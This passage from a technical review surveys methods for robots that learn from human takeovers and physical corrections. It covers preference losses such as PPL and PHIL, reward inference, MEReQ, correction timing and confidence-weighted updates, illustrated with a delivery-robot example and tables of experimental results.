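The bound is too loose to determine that horizon, so the case for any particular value has to come from experiments. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and $M = 3$, so that no action is more than about 20 times as probable as another. Then even if $\epsilon$ and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ are both zero, the expression in the outer brackets exceeds 1 once $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ passes about 0.045. At that point the bound rules nothing out, because the gap can never be larger than $U/(1-\gamma)$. $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is also unlikely to be small for a good robot, because the robot spends most of its time on clear pavement, while the pairs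 come from moments around a takeover.

### Five drivers and three simulated tasks

In the human experiment, five university students with driving licences and video game experience used a game controller to supervise a car in the MetaDrive simulator. They first practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. Cai and colleagues asked them to take over only when the forecast path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. Each takeover method trained for 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes with PPL, and the trained cars then drove alone on unfamiliar roads. With Ensemble-DAgger and Thrifty-DAgger, the robot decides when to ask the human to take over.

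| Method | Steps from the person | Success in tests | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 20,000 | 0% | 16% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% | 40% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% | 45% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 23% | 62% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% | 70% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% | 62% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 46% | 71% |
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% | 90% |

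PPL's success rate was 30 percentage points higher than Proxy Value Propagation's, with about 40 per cent less human driving. That lead is large compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 7 or 8 points for both methods. But 10,000 steps is a short training period. Peng and colleagues reached 86 per cent with Proxy Value Propagation after 40,000 steps in their own experiments, so the table mainly shows which methods learn fastest at the start.

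Cai and colleagues also used simulated supervisors in two robot-arm tasks: wiping marks off a whiteboard and placing a metal ring over a peg. The table gives each method's success rate, followed by the number of supervisor steps out of all training steps.

| Task | Supervisor's own success | PPL | Proxy Value Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 83% | 80% (1,200 of 6,000) | 56% (2,500 of 10,000) |
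| Wiping | 84% | 80% (200 of 2,000) | 58% (2,300 of 4,000) |
| Ring and peg | 60% | 51% (48,000 of 200,000) | 35% (49,000 of 200,000) |

In the driving task, the simulated supervisor used the same forecast to decide when to take over, regardless of the method being trained. Better-timed takeovers alone can't explain PPL's lead in that task, so the way PPL learns from them must matter. On the ring task, PPL needed almost as much help as Proxy Value Propagation but made better use of it.

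Cai and colleagues then removed or changed parts of PPL in the driving task, again with a simulated supervisor and 10,000 training steps:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full PPL | 81% |
| Forecasts that treat other traffic as stationary | 78% |
| Cloning loss only | 42% |
| Preference loss only | 4% |
| Copying the correction in the forecast states | 36% |
| Random action in place of the correction | 45% |
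| Random action in place of the rejected action | 38% |

Applying the correction to forecast states helped only when PPL treated it as a preference. When the agent copied the correction in those states, it did slightly worse than when it ignored the states. This fits the cart example, where a hard left at step 64 might be better than driving on but is still a bad action to copy.

The benefit also depends on the form of the preference loss, not just on good labels. DPO, an established alternative, did about as well, with 80 per cent, but it needs a reference policy, which Cai and colleagues trained on 10,000 steps of expert driving. Two other losses, IPO and SLiC-HF, reached only 35 and 32 per cent on the same task, less than the agent achieved with no preference loss.

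The best horizon for driving was four steps, or 0.4 seconds. Success rose as the horizon grew from two steps to four, then levelled off and eventually fell. With any horizon from three to five, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than Proxy Value Propagation did after 15,000, so the horizon doesn't have to be exact. Cai and colleagues also used four steps for wiping and six for the ring task. These extensions are short; four steps would take the delivery robot less than half the distance to the cart.

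To test how PPL handles poor forecasts, Cai and colleagues added random errors to the predicted states. PPL still outperformed the other methods with errors of up to 25 per cent of the state's size in driving and wiping, and 12.5 per cent in the ring task. Random errors are a relatively easy test because they point in different directions and partly average out, whereas a forecast that always ignores pedestrians' movement repeats the same mistake. The test also changed only the predicted states, and didn't check whether a person would have wanted the same correction there.

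On the project page, Cai and colleagues say PPL is also robust to imperfect experts. The simulated supervisors were imperfect, as their success rates show. But the paper has no test in which the supervisor gets steadily worse, and it lists accurate, optimal corrections among the method's assumptions. All the experiments were in simulation.

Real people's corrections of a physical robot arm offer some indirect support for extending a correction to steps the agent never took. Wang and Fitzgerald compared two ways of modeling a person's preference for their correction over the robot's abandoned plan. One compared the average values of the two paths. The other divided both paths into 30 points and assumed that the person preferred the correction at every point. The point-by-point version scored 0.07 on a measure of error in guessing the person's goal, where 0 is perfect, and the single comparison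 scored 0.70. A correction thus seems to contain useful information along its whole length. But Wang and Fitzgerald compared where the arm went with where it would have gone, while PPL also assumes that the person's action at one moment would still have been a good response later on. Researchers could test this assumption directly in a simulator by letting the agent drive on to a forecast state and asking the person to take over there.

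### Comparing two plans from the same state

Jiang and colleagues avoid that assumption in PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), their headset system for robot arms. The headset shows the policy's plan for the next second and a half as the path of the gripper's two tips, drawn in the room, where depth is easier to judge than on a flat screen.

Many robot policies can't easily calculate the probability of a movement. To compare a rejected plan with the movement the arm made instead from the same state, PHIL therefore uses the policy's ordinary imitation loss $\ell$, which is low for movements the policy reproduces well. If $A^+$ is the executed movement, $A^-$ the rejected plan and $c$ what the policy observed at the start, the preference loss is

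$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell(A^-,c) - \ell(A^+,c))\big)\big].$$

Training adds this term to the imitation loss on the original demonstrations. For the delivery robot, PHIL would compare the plan made at step 60 with what the robot did from step 60 onwards. It wouldn't need to predict where the cart or a pedestrian would be, or what the supervisor would have done at step 64 of a drive that never happened. But the robot also wouldn't learn from this comparison what to do if it ever reached the position it would have been in at that step.

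PHIL's labels still involve some guesswork, because the executed movement can include steps after the person has let go. At the delivery robot's ten steps a second, a second and a half is 15 steps. The plan from step 60 would be compared with 12 steps of the supervisor's driving and 3 of the robot's. The plan from step 65 would be compared with 7 of the supervisor's and 8 of the robot's, so most of the "correction" would be the robot's own driving. The supervisor was presumably happy with the robot's driving when they let go, but that is weaker evidence than a correction.

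Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot. They collected five episodes of corrections for each combination of policy, task and number of demonstrations, and tested each trained policy 25 times. HG-DAgger learned from takeovers made without the headset.

| Policy | Before corrections | HG-DAgger | PHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, four tasks | 30.0% | 44.0% | 70.3% |
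| X-VLA, a large pretrained model, three tasks | 31.6% | 57.8% | 76.9% |

These averages combine the effects of earlier takeovers and the preference loss. To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues trained the diffusion policy with each method on each kind of correction, using the smallest number of demonstrations. The mixed data came from two episodes with the headset and three without.

| Corrections | HG-DAgger, mean success | PHIL's training method, mean success |
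|---|---|---|
| Without the headset | 37% | 31% |
| With the headset | 40% | 54% |
| Mixed | 52% | 12% |

The preference loss helped only with corrections made using the headset. On the mixed data it did worse than the original policy, which averaged 16 per cent, while HG-DAgger did almost as well as PHIL at its best. One possible explanation is that early and late takeovers produce conflicting pairs. A late correction often begins by moving the arm back from a mistake, while an early one keeps it moving towards the goal. If the arm is in a similar position in both cases, the preference loss pushes the policy in opposite directions. The poor result on mixed data is a serious practical weakness, because a real operator will sometimes notice a problem early and sometimes late.

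Corrections made with the headset also cut the number of unnecessary recovery movements by HG-DAgger policies, from 214 to 21 in 120 successful runs.

PHIL collects its rejected plans from a fixed version of the policy, so they go out of date as training changes the policy. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) creates new pairs throughout training by comparing the expert's driving with the car's latest predictions. In its simulator, a program with perfect knowledge of the traffic takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when the car's steering differs too much from the program's. The car first copies these corrections and then learns from the pairs. It scored 12.5 per cent higher than the previous best method on a driving benchmark, but the whole gain can't be attributed to the pairs because the design also changed how the car controls its speed and steering.

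Shorter comparisons give the two movements less time to diverge. In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare stretches of ten actions, about a third of a second on their robot arm. They warn that longer stretches give noisier comparisons even when both start in the same state, because the person keeps reacting to what happens while the robot's plan is fixed at the start. They leave the original policy unchanged and use the learned preferences to steer its choice of movements while it runs. On four tasks that involved plugging in connectors, this raised success from 69 to 90.5 per cent over 200 attempts. Copying the same corrections gave 84.5 per cent, or 12 fewer successes, and some of that gap could be luck.

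As with PPL, preferences alone were not enough. When Tang and colleagues removed the two parts of the training that limited how strongly preferences steered the robot, success fell back to 69 per cent, even after they had weakened the steering to keep the robot stable. One part used the original demonstrations to discourage changes to movements that were already good.

When Tang and colleagues reversed pairs at random, the wrong labels reduced success to 63.5 per cent, below that of the unassisted policy. Each step added to PPL's horizon carries a similar risk, but its wrong labels would tend to cluster just before a collision instead of occurring at random.

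## Inferring the goal behind a correction

The delivery robot's supervisor steered left at step 60 to avoid a parked cart. If the cart is parked further to the left tomorrow, the robot should pass it on the right. But a policy that has learned to copy the supervisor's steering, or to prefer it to driving on, has only learned to go left. A robot that had inferred that the supervisor was avoiding the cart could work out which side to pass on.

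Reward inference, also known as inverse reinforcement learning, means working out which goal or reward would explain a person's behaviour. A goal carries over to new situations because it scores outcomes and leaves the choice of action open. For example, a robot with the goal "keep away from carts" gives a low score to any path close to a cart, so it can look for a better path even in a street where nobody has corrected it.

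*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of learning in a simulation of a robot carrying coffee past a laptop. One version bent its planned path in the direction of each push and kept the bent path. The other treated the bent path as evidence of how much the person cared about avoiding the laptop, then replanned the whole route. After four corrections, the second version kept clear of the laptop by itself. The first fixed only the stretch around each push and needed more corrections.

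### The noisily rational model

People don't always choose the best action, so one clumsy correction shouldn't rule out a goal. Most methods therefore assume that people are noisily rational: they can do anything, but they are more likely to do things that serve their goal well. If $\theta$ is a candidate goal and $Q_\theta(s,h)$ is the value of action $h$ in state $s$ under that goal, the probability that the person chooses $h$ is

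$$P(h \mid s,\theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,h)}}{\sum_{h'} e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,h')}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ describes how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and at a very high $\beta$ they almost always choose the best action. (MILE makes the same assumption, but uses it to learn the person's policy rather than their goal.)

The agent starts with a probability $b(\theta)$ for each candidate goal and updates it after a correction by Bayes' rule:

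$$b'(\theta) = \frac{P(h \mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(h \mid s,\theta')\,b(\theta')}.$$

A goal gains probability if it made the correction more likely than the other goals did.

In this example, the delivery robot's destination has two doors, some way beyond the cart, and the robot was heading for the right-hand one. The supervisor may have wanted the robot to keep away from carts, or to use the left-hand door. The table gives invented values for three actions the supervisor could take at step 60, and the probabilities those values produce when $\beta = 1$.

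| Action | Value for "keep away from carts" | Probability | Value for "use the left-hand door" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 2 | 42% | 2 | 67% |
| Steer right | 2 | 42% | 0 | 9% |
| Brake | 1 | 16% | 1 | 24% |

The supervisor steers left. If the robot thought the two goals equally likely beforehand, the probability of "use the left-hand door" rises to 0.67/(0.67 + 0.42), or about 61 per cent. Steering left serves both goals equally well, but a supervisor who only wanted to avoid the cart might just as easily have gone right. If the robot had initially been 80 per cent sure that the goal was to avoid carts, the probability of the left-hand door goal would rise only from 20 to 28 per cent.

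However reliable the supervisor is (that is, however high $\beta$ is), a person avoiding the cart still goes left half the time. If the two goals start out equally likely, this one action can therefore never raise the probability that the door is the goal above two thirds.

The supervisor steered left for 12 steps, and the robot would be overconfident if it treated each step as separate evidence. Applying the same update 12 times would raise the probability that the goal is the door above 99 per cent, but the supervisor probably made one decision and carried it out for 1.2 seconds.

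### From a push to a reward

The update is quick with only two goals and three actions, but a robot arm has a continuous range of movements and possible goals, and it has to respond while the person is still pushing. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) made the update fast enough for this in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*. Until then, robot arms commonly gave way when pushed and went back to their old path when released.

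Their robot scores a path $\xi$ by adding up its features and weighting them:

$$R(\xi;\theta) = \theta\cdot\Phi(\xi).$$

$\Phi(\xi)$ contains the total of each feature, such as height above the table, along the path $\xi$, and $\theta$ contains the weights, which only the person knows. When the person pushes, the robot bends its planned path $\xi_R$ smoothly in the direction of the force, keeping both ends fixed. It assumes the bent path $\xi_H$ is roughly what the person wanted.

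The robot then looks for weights that make $\xi_H$ score much better than $\xi_R$, without moving far from its present weights $\theta_t$. In other words, it maximises

$$\theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\theta-\theta_t\rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big).$$

A correction that increases a feature raises that feature's weight. For the delivery robot, with $\alpha = 0.5$, a correction that adds 0.4 to the path's clearance from carts and 0.1 to its closeness to the left-hand door would add 0.2 to the clearance weight and 0.05 to the door weight. The robot immediately replans its path with the new weights, so it will also stay further from the next cart.

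This shortcut is faster than applying Bayes' rule in full because the robot keeps a single best guess at the weights instead of a probability for every goal. Losey and colleagues compared the two in a simulation small enough to compute the full update. When the simulated person followed the noisily rational model, the shortcut did modestly worse, with a normalised loss of 0.62 against 0.55 for the full update. But with only a single guess, the robot has no record of other goals that fit the push about as well.

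Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm carrying a cup. Their tasks were to make it keep the cup upright, carry it lower or avoid a laptop. They used less force and spent less time in contact with the learning arm than with one that returned to its old path after each push, and the learning arm's movement was closer to what they intended. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other arm, but they did not find it any more predictable.

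The inference in that study was easy because Bajcsy and colleagues gave the arm only two features, speed and whichever one was wrong in that task, so it never had to work out which feature a push was meant to correct. The study also doesn't show that inferring a goal beats copying the correction, since the arm used for comparison learned nothing. The arm that did learn used what it learned to finish the same task. Bajcsy and colleagues left open when it should apply a learned goal to a new task, although that is the main reason to infer a goal.

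With more features, a single push can change several at once. Somebody who pulls the cup down towards the table may also tilt it, and the update above then teaches the arm that tilting is good. Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the weight of the feature that the push had changed most. In simulation, a clumsy person corrected this version at 3.6 time steps on average, compared with 5.2 when the arm updated every weight.

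A study with 12 people gave more mixed results. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, updating one feature at a time led to more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the angle from unintended changes but learned the height less well. Participants spent about the same time and force on both versions. The feature that changes most is a reasonable guess at what the person meant to correct, but a push can change another feature more than the intended one.

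### Corrections that belong together

Sometimes a person has to make one thing worse to fix another. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carried a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person could push only one arm at a time, so moving the first arm towards the right place squeezed or stretched the bag, and moving the second restored its shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone concludes that the person doesn't care about the bag.

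Their solution is to score the whole sequence of corrections. If $\xi_i$ is the path after correction $i$ and $a_i$ is the force the person applied, a sequence of $K$ corrections gets the score

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha^{K-i} R(\xi_i;\theta) - \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert a_i\rVert^2.$$

Paths that serve the goal raise the score $D(\theta)$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly effort lowers it. The parameter $\alpha$ reduces the weight of earlier corrections. The robot takes the probability of the sequence of corrections to be proportional to $e^{D(\theta)-D^*(\theta)}$, where $D^*(\theta)$ is the best score that any sequence of $K$ corrections could have reached under the same goal.

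If nobody can move the bag without briefly squeezing it, even the best possible sequence, $D^*$, includes some squeezing. The squeezing in the first push therefore counts for little against the goal of protecting the bag when the robot makes the comparison with $D^*$. Finding $D^*$ is slow, but the robot can do it before the task starts because $D^*$ doesn't depend on what the person does.

Nine people corrected the arms in five runs each, and the robot had to choose among three candidate rewards:

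| How the robot interpreted the corrections | Correct reward chosen |
|---|---|
| As a sequence | 82% |
| By the final path only | 53% |
| Each correction separately | 31% |

Treating the corrections as separate events was no better than ignoring them, since random guessing would be right a third of the time. More corrections didn't help, and sometimes the right reward was the most likely at first but not later. In a simpler simulated task with one moving robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections, because people could fix everything wrong with the path.

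Li and colleagues told participants which of the three rewards to teach. Outside an experiment, somebody has to supply the list of candidate rewards. Mehta and Losey (2022) point out in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that methods combining several kinds of feedback need either such prior information about the person's possible tasks or reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour.

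### MEReQ: inferring only the difference

The delivery robot already drives well for most of its route. Inferring the supervisor's entire reward from a few takeovers would mean relearning that it should make progress, stay on the pavement and drive smoothly, when all the supervisor objected to was how close it came to a cart. MEReQ, from Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, infers only the difference between the two rewards:

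$$r_{\text{person}} = r_{\text{agent}} + \theta_R\cdot f_R.$$

The features $f_R$ are the ones on which the person and the agent may disagree, and $\theta_R$ contains their weights, which start at zero. To estimate the weights, MEReQ adds up each feature over the stretches the person drove. It then runs the current policy in a simulator to work out its total for each feature over the same number of steps. If the person stays further from carts than the policy does, the weight on clearance goes up. The policy then trains with the new weights, and the cycle repeats until the totals roughly match.

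The agent may not know its original reward, since engineers often have only the finished policy. MEReQ avoids the problem by assuming that the policy is itself noisily rational with respect to that reward, so its probabilities already reflect how good each action was. With the settings for randomness at 1, the new policy is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi(a\mid s)\, e^{Q_R(s,a)},$$

where $Q_R$ is the value that the difference in reward adds, including its effects on later steps. If the old policy drives on towards the cart with probability 0.8 and steers left or brakes with probability 0.1 each, and $Q_R$ is −3, 0 and −1 for the three actions, the new probabilities are about 23, 57 and 21 per cent. Where carts play no part, $Q_R$ is the same for every action and the robot drives as before.

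In one test task, a simulated car that changed lanes freely had to learn to prefer the right-hand lane. In the other, a robot arm had to learn to push a wine bottle near its base so that the bottle wouldn't tip. The table shows how many steps the supervisor had to control before they needed to take over less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Task and supervisor | MEReQ | Whole reward, starting from the old policy | Whole reward, starting from scratch |
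|---|---|---|---|
| Lane, simulated supervisor | 2,252 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Bottle, simulated supervisor | 2,342 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Lane, human supervisor | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Bottle, human supervisor and real arm | 423 | 564 | 879 |

MEReQ needed the least help in every row, but each method had only three trials with a human supervisor, and MEReQ's lead on the bottle task was small.

The human trials didn't include any method that copies the supervisor's actions. In simulation, Chen and colleagues also tested HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression, which both needed more help than MEReQ on average. On the bottle task, once the supervisor was needed no more than 10 per cent of the time, MEReQ's policy scored −141 on the supervisor's reward, compared with −158 for HG-DAgger and −116 for the supervisor. Inferring the whole reward from the old policy scored −214, so a method that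 infers a goal can do worse than one that copies if it needs more data to find the goal.

MEReQ can also learn from the times the person does not intervene. Like Expert Intervention Learning, it treats the first part of each stretch the agent controlled as good enough, and it adds those steps to the ones the person took. Leaving out the agent's steps raised the help needed on the bottle task from 2,342 steps to 3,338, but made no clear difference on the lane task.

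Much of MEReQ's efficiency comes from having engineers name the features on which the person might disagree. In these tasks, they knew which features to name because they had written the simulated supervisor's reward themselves. The method also needs a simulator to retrain the policy between rounds of supervision, and a delivery company may not have one for a crowded pavement.

### What the moment of takeover adds

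So far the robot has used only what the supervisor did after taking over, but the timing of the takeover is also evidence. The supervisor waited until step 60, a second before the collision. Somebody who wanted the robot to use the left-hand door had no reason to wait for the cart, and could have stepped in whenever the robot was heading for the wrong door. If a takeover at that moment has a probability of 10 per cent under "keep away from carts" and 2 per cent under "use the left-hand door", then combining the timing with the steering lowers the probability that the goal was "use the left-hand door" from 61 to 24 per cent.

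In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Anjiabei Wang, Shuangge Wang and Tesca Fitzgerald tested whether the timing of real corrections is informative enough to help infer the goal. They used data from their earlier experiment, in which 120 people from a university community each supervised a robot arm for an hour. The arm tried 64 times per person to put blocks of four shapes into matching coloured holes, and participants could grab and move it whenever they liked. The experiment produced 7,435 runs and 3,585 corrections.

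The robot followed prepared paths, some of which ended slightly off target or at the wrong hole, but participants believed that it was learning from them and that its successes would increase their pay. Everyone got the full bonus regardless. Because the corrections did not affect the robot's behaviour, the data can show what prompts people to step in, but not how they adapt to a robot that improves.

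To find out what prompts a correction, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald trained a neural network to predict the moment from seven features of the robot's motion:

- how well its velocity matched that of a smooth path to the goal
- how far its position was from that path
- whether it was moving straight towards the goal
- whether it kept a steady direction
- how clearly its motion revealed where it was going
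- how far it still had to go
- how much its latest movement had lengthened the route.

The comparison used only the last feature because it represents the usual noisily rational account in which people step in when the robot becomes inefficient.

All seven features together predicted corrections better than route length alone, especially when the data included late corrections, but no single feature was decisive. Removing route length made the predictions worse in most of the data, so the usual account based on route length is partly right. Moving straight towards the goal mattered for corrections before the final approach, while a steady direction mattered only once the very last corrections were included. Removing the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions. People seem to react more to whether the robot is moving as they expect than to how far it has left to go.

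Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald also conclude that people respond to the history of the motion, not just its present state. That is plausible, but comparing the two versions of the network can't establish it, because both had access to the history.

They then turned the prediction round. For each possible goal, the network predicts when somebody with that goal would have stepped in, and goals that fit the actual moment gain probability. The combined estimate is

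$$P(g \mid t_c, c, \xi) \propto P(t_c \mid g,\xi)^{0.8}\, P(c \mid g)^{0.2},$$

where $g$ is a possible goal, $t_c$ is the moment of the correction, $\xi$ is the robot's planned path, and $c$ is where the person grabbed the gripper and which way they first moved it. The exponents set how much timing and location count.

For corrections in the first 90 per cent of the planned movement, combining timing and location gave a more accurate estimate of the goal than either alone when the person had only just begun to move the arm. A robot could use that early estimate to help finish moving the arm instead of waiting for the person to do it all.

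When the data included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, the combined estimate was worse than location alone. People often waited until the arm was almost at the board, and by then the place where they grabbed it was almost enough to identify the goal. Part of the loss may come from the formula. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald had chosen the exponent of 0.8 using corrections from the first 80 per cent of the movement, and it gives location very little weight when location is most informative. With an exponent of 0 for timing, the combined estimate would equal the estimate from location.

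Timing also added nothing once the robot had the release position, because people usually let go of the gripper very close to the right hole. Timing may help a driving robot more, even after the takeover ends. For example, the delivery robot's supervisor lets go at step 72, just past the cart, and that position doesn't show which door they had in mind. Nobody has tested timing on a task like that with these methods.

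### Learning values from before and after the takeover

Wang and Fitzgerald followed this up with the preference pairs described earlier. They kept only corrections from the first 90 per cent of the planned movement, which left 876, about a quarter of the original number. The rest came in the last tenth, where timing had been least useful.

For the pairs from before the takeover, Wang and Fitzgerald tried two ideas about how the person's opinion of the robot changes. In the first, it gets slightly worse at each moment until the person takes over. In the second, it improves up to some unknown point and then gets worse. They trained a value function on each set of pairs and used it to guess the goal and to forecast how many seconds remained until the person stepped in.

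| Preference pairs | Error in guessing the goal | Error in forecasting the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Correction against plan, as whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Correction against plan, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Value falls steadily before the takeover | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Value rises, then falls | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The forecasting errors are averages over several settings. Assuming a steady fall worked better than assuming a rise and fall on both tasks, although a steady fall can't be true of every run. For the delivery robot, it would rank each step above the next throughout 44 steps of faultless driving. The assumption seems to work because it compares only neighbouring moments, so a wrong comparison early in the run implies little about the rest. Comparing every moment with every later one made the guesses about goals worse on average.

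The order of events carries information. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the history of values, five of the six models they compared made worse forecasts. The exception was the model that had learned only from point-by-point comparisons after the takeover.

The model that did well at both tasks had two value functions, one for each side of the takeover. It wasn't significantly better than the best single source on either task, so its advantage is that one model can do both. Its performance held up with people who weren't in the training data, while an adapted version of MILE became significantly worse at inferring their goals. These people came from the same participant pool and worked with the same board and holes, so this didn't test the model on new tasks.

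The type of value function mattered even more than the choice of pairs. With point-by-point pairs, a neural network had an error of 0.07 and a weighted sum of the same features had an error of 1.57. MEReQ and the methods for physical corrections and sequences all use weighted sums, so they may miss goals that depend on combinations of features.

Wang and Fitzgerald trained the models with the true goal of each run as the right answer, which a robot at work doesn't have. They also haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it is unknown whether the values would reduce later corrections.

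### A correction that two goals explain equally well

In the first example, the steering gave evidence about the goal only because the supervisor chose left over right. If there is a wall to the right of the cart, the supervisor can't steer right. Steering left has a value of 2 and braking a value of 1 under both goals, so the supervisor steers left with a probability of 73 per cent whichever goal is correct. The robot's belief therefore stays at 50 per cent for each goal, even after a hundred identical takeovers.

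The robot could still drive well past that wall, because either goal leads it to the left. Chen and colleagues note that several rewards can produce the same best policy, and that a policy whose feature totals match the person's will perform as well as the person's, whichever weights the person really has. This holds for situations like the ones in the data. But on a street where the carts are on the left and the customer is behind the right-hand door, the two goals lead to different places. An inferred goal should have been better than a copied action in this kind of new situation.

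Full Bayesian updating preserves the tie, so the robot remains uncertain whether the supervisor cared about the cart or the door. The update for physical corrections raises both weights by the same amount, so the robot will avoid carts and also go to the left-hand door. If the supervisor cared only about the cart, they now have to correct a mistake that the robot didn't make before. Updating one feature at a time makes the robot pick whichever feature changed more, which in a near tie depends on how the engineers scaled the features. With MEReQ, the engineers may have listed only distance to carts among the features that could differ, in which case the robot will settle on carts because the door wasn't on the list.

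More evidence can show which goal is more likely if it comes from a situation where the supervisor would respond differently under each goal. After the takeover, the robot could head for the right-hand door again and see whether the supervisor intervenes. If a supervisor who only cares about carts would allow this 95 per cent of the time, and one who wants the left-hand door would allow it 10 per cent of the time, silence lowers the probability that the supervisor wants the left-hand door from 50 to just under 10 per cent. If the supervisor has stopped watching, silence is equally likely under both goals, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

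Choosing actions to gain information is a separate skill, and the robots in the physical correction studies lack it. They always act on their current best guess. Bajcsy and colleagues expected that a robot with many features would need to gather information actively to find out what a person was correcting. The delivery robot could more easily ask the customer which door they want.

Asking about doors and carts helps only if the real reason is one of the two. If the supervisor was steering around a patch of ice that the robot can't detect, the probabilities of the two wrong goals will still add up to 100 per cent.

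## Corrections about things the agent does not represent

Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor steered left at step 60 because the ground in front of the cart was wet. The log is the same as before. The robot has features for clearance from carts and closeness to the left-hand door but none for wetness, so reward inference can only attribute the steering to those two features.

More takeovers like this one can make the error worse. Puddles form along the kerb, where people also park carts. If the supervisor steers around ten puddles beside carts, five times to the left and five to the right, the probabilities from the two-door example would make the robot more than 99 per cent sure that the goal is to keep away from carts, because somebody who wanted the left-hand door would rarely steer right. The robot would then keep well clear of carts on dry days and drive through any puddle without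 a cart beside it.

A takeover at one of those isolated puddles would be better evidence, since neither goal explains it well. But the Bayesian update would still raise the probability of whichever listed goal explains it better.

### Measuring whether any goal fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) measure how well the goals on the agent's list explain a person's behaviour. They use $\beta$, the constant in the noisily rational model that describes how reliably people act on their goals. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the goal and call the estimate situational confidence. If a person's behaviour looks almost random under every goal on the list, the best estimate of $\beta$ is low for all of them, which suggests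 that the real goal isn't on the list.

The full calculation is too slow while somebody is pushing on a robot arm, so they use a shortcut. People don't want to push harder than they need to. If a push was about a feature the robot knows, it should be close to the weakest push that would have changed that feature by the same amount. With $u_H$ for the actual push and $u_H^*$ for the weakest one, the estimate is

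$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is how much the person minds the effort.

For example, suppose a robot arm represents only its height above the table, and a person pushes it with 10 newtons of force. Let $k$ be 3 and $\lambda$ be 1. If the downward part of the push is 9.8 newtons, nearly all the effort went into changing the height, and $\hat\beta$ is about 0.38. If the push is mostly sideways, with a downward part of only 2 newtons, $\hat\beta$ is about 0.016, or 24 times lower, so the person was probably trying to correct something other than height.

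The robot then learns in proportion to its confidence:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a known feature explains the correction. With $p = 1$ this is the earlier update for physical corrections. With $p = 0.1$, a takeover that would have raised the weight on clearance from carts by 0.2 raises it by 0.02. To work out $p$, the robot compares $\hat\beta$ with its values for practice pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.

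Those practice pushes came from 12 people who each corrected an arm once as it carried a cup. The robot's confidence was significantly higher when its list of features included the one they were correcting. In the main study, 12 participants corrected an arm that carried its cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the relevant feature was missing, the arm that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour than one that treated every push as reliable, but there was no significant difference when the feature was present. Participants noticed less unwanted learning in the arm that estimated its confidence, but they didn't rate it significantly better at understanding the task, which makes sense because ignoring a push doesn't teach the arm what the push was for.

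The method requires no extra work from the supervisor, but they would have to keep steering the robot around puddles indefinitely. It also fails in the opening example. Steering left is an efficient way to get further from the cart, so the robot's confidence would be high and it would learn the wrong lesson almost fully.

Bobu and colleagues found the same weakness when 12 people guided a robot arm to keep its cup away from their bodies, a goal the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, the robot rightly had low confidence in every goal. From another, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot became confident that those people were avoiding the laptop. Other people's paths passed close to the laptop, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again. A robot therefore needs varied corrections to discover that a feature is missing,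 and ten corrections around puddles that are all beside carts aren't varied enough.

Low confidence can also come from a wrong model of how people behave. When people demonstrated keeping a cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured going straight down and staying there. After a single demonstration, the robot was unsure of the goal even though it had the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this problem from a missing feature.

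### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) present FERL, a method in which the robot asks the person for feature traces when its confidence is low. To give a trace, the person moves the robot from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. If the feature is closeness to a laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and pulls the arm away, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

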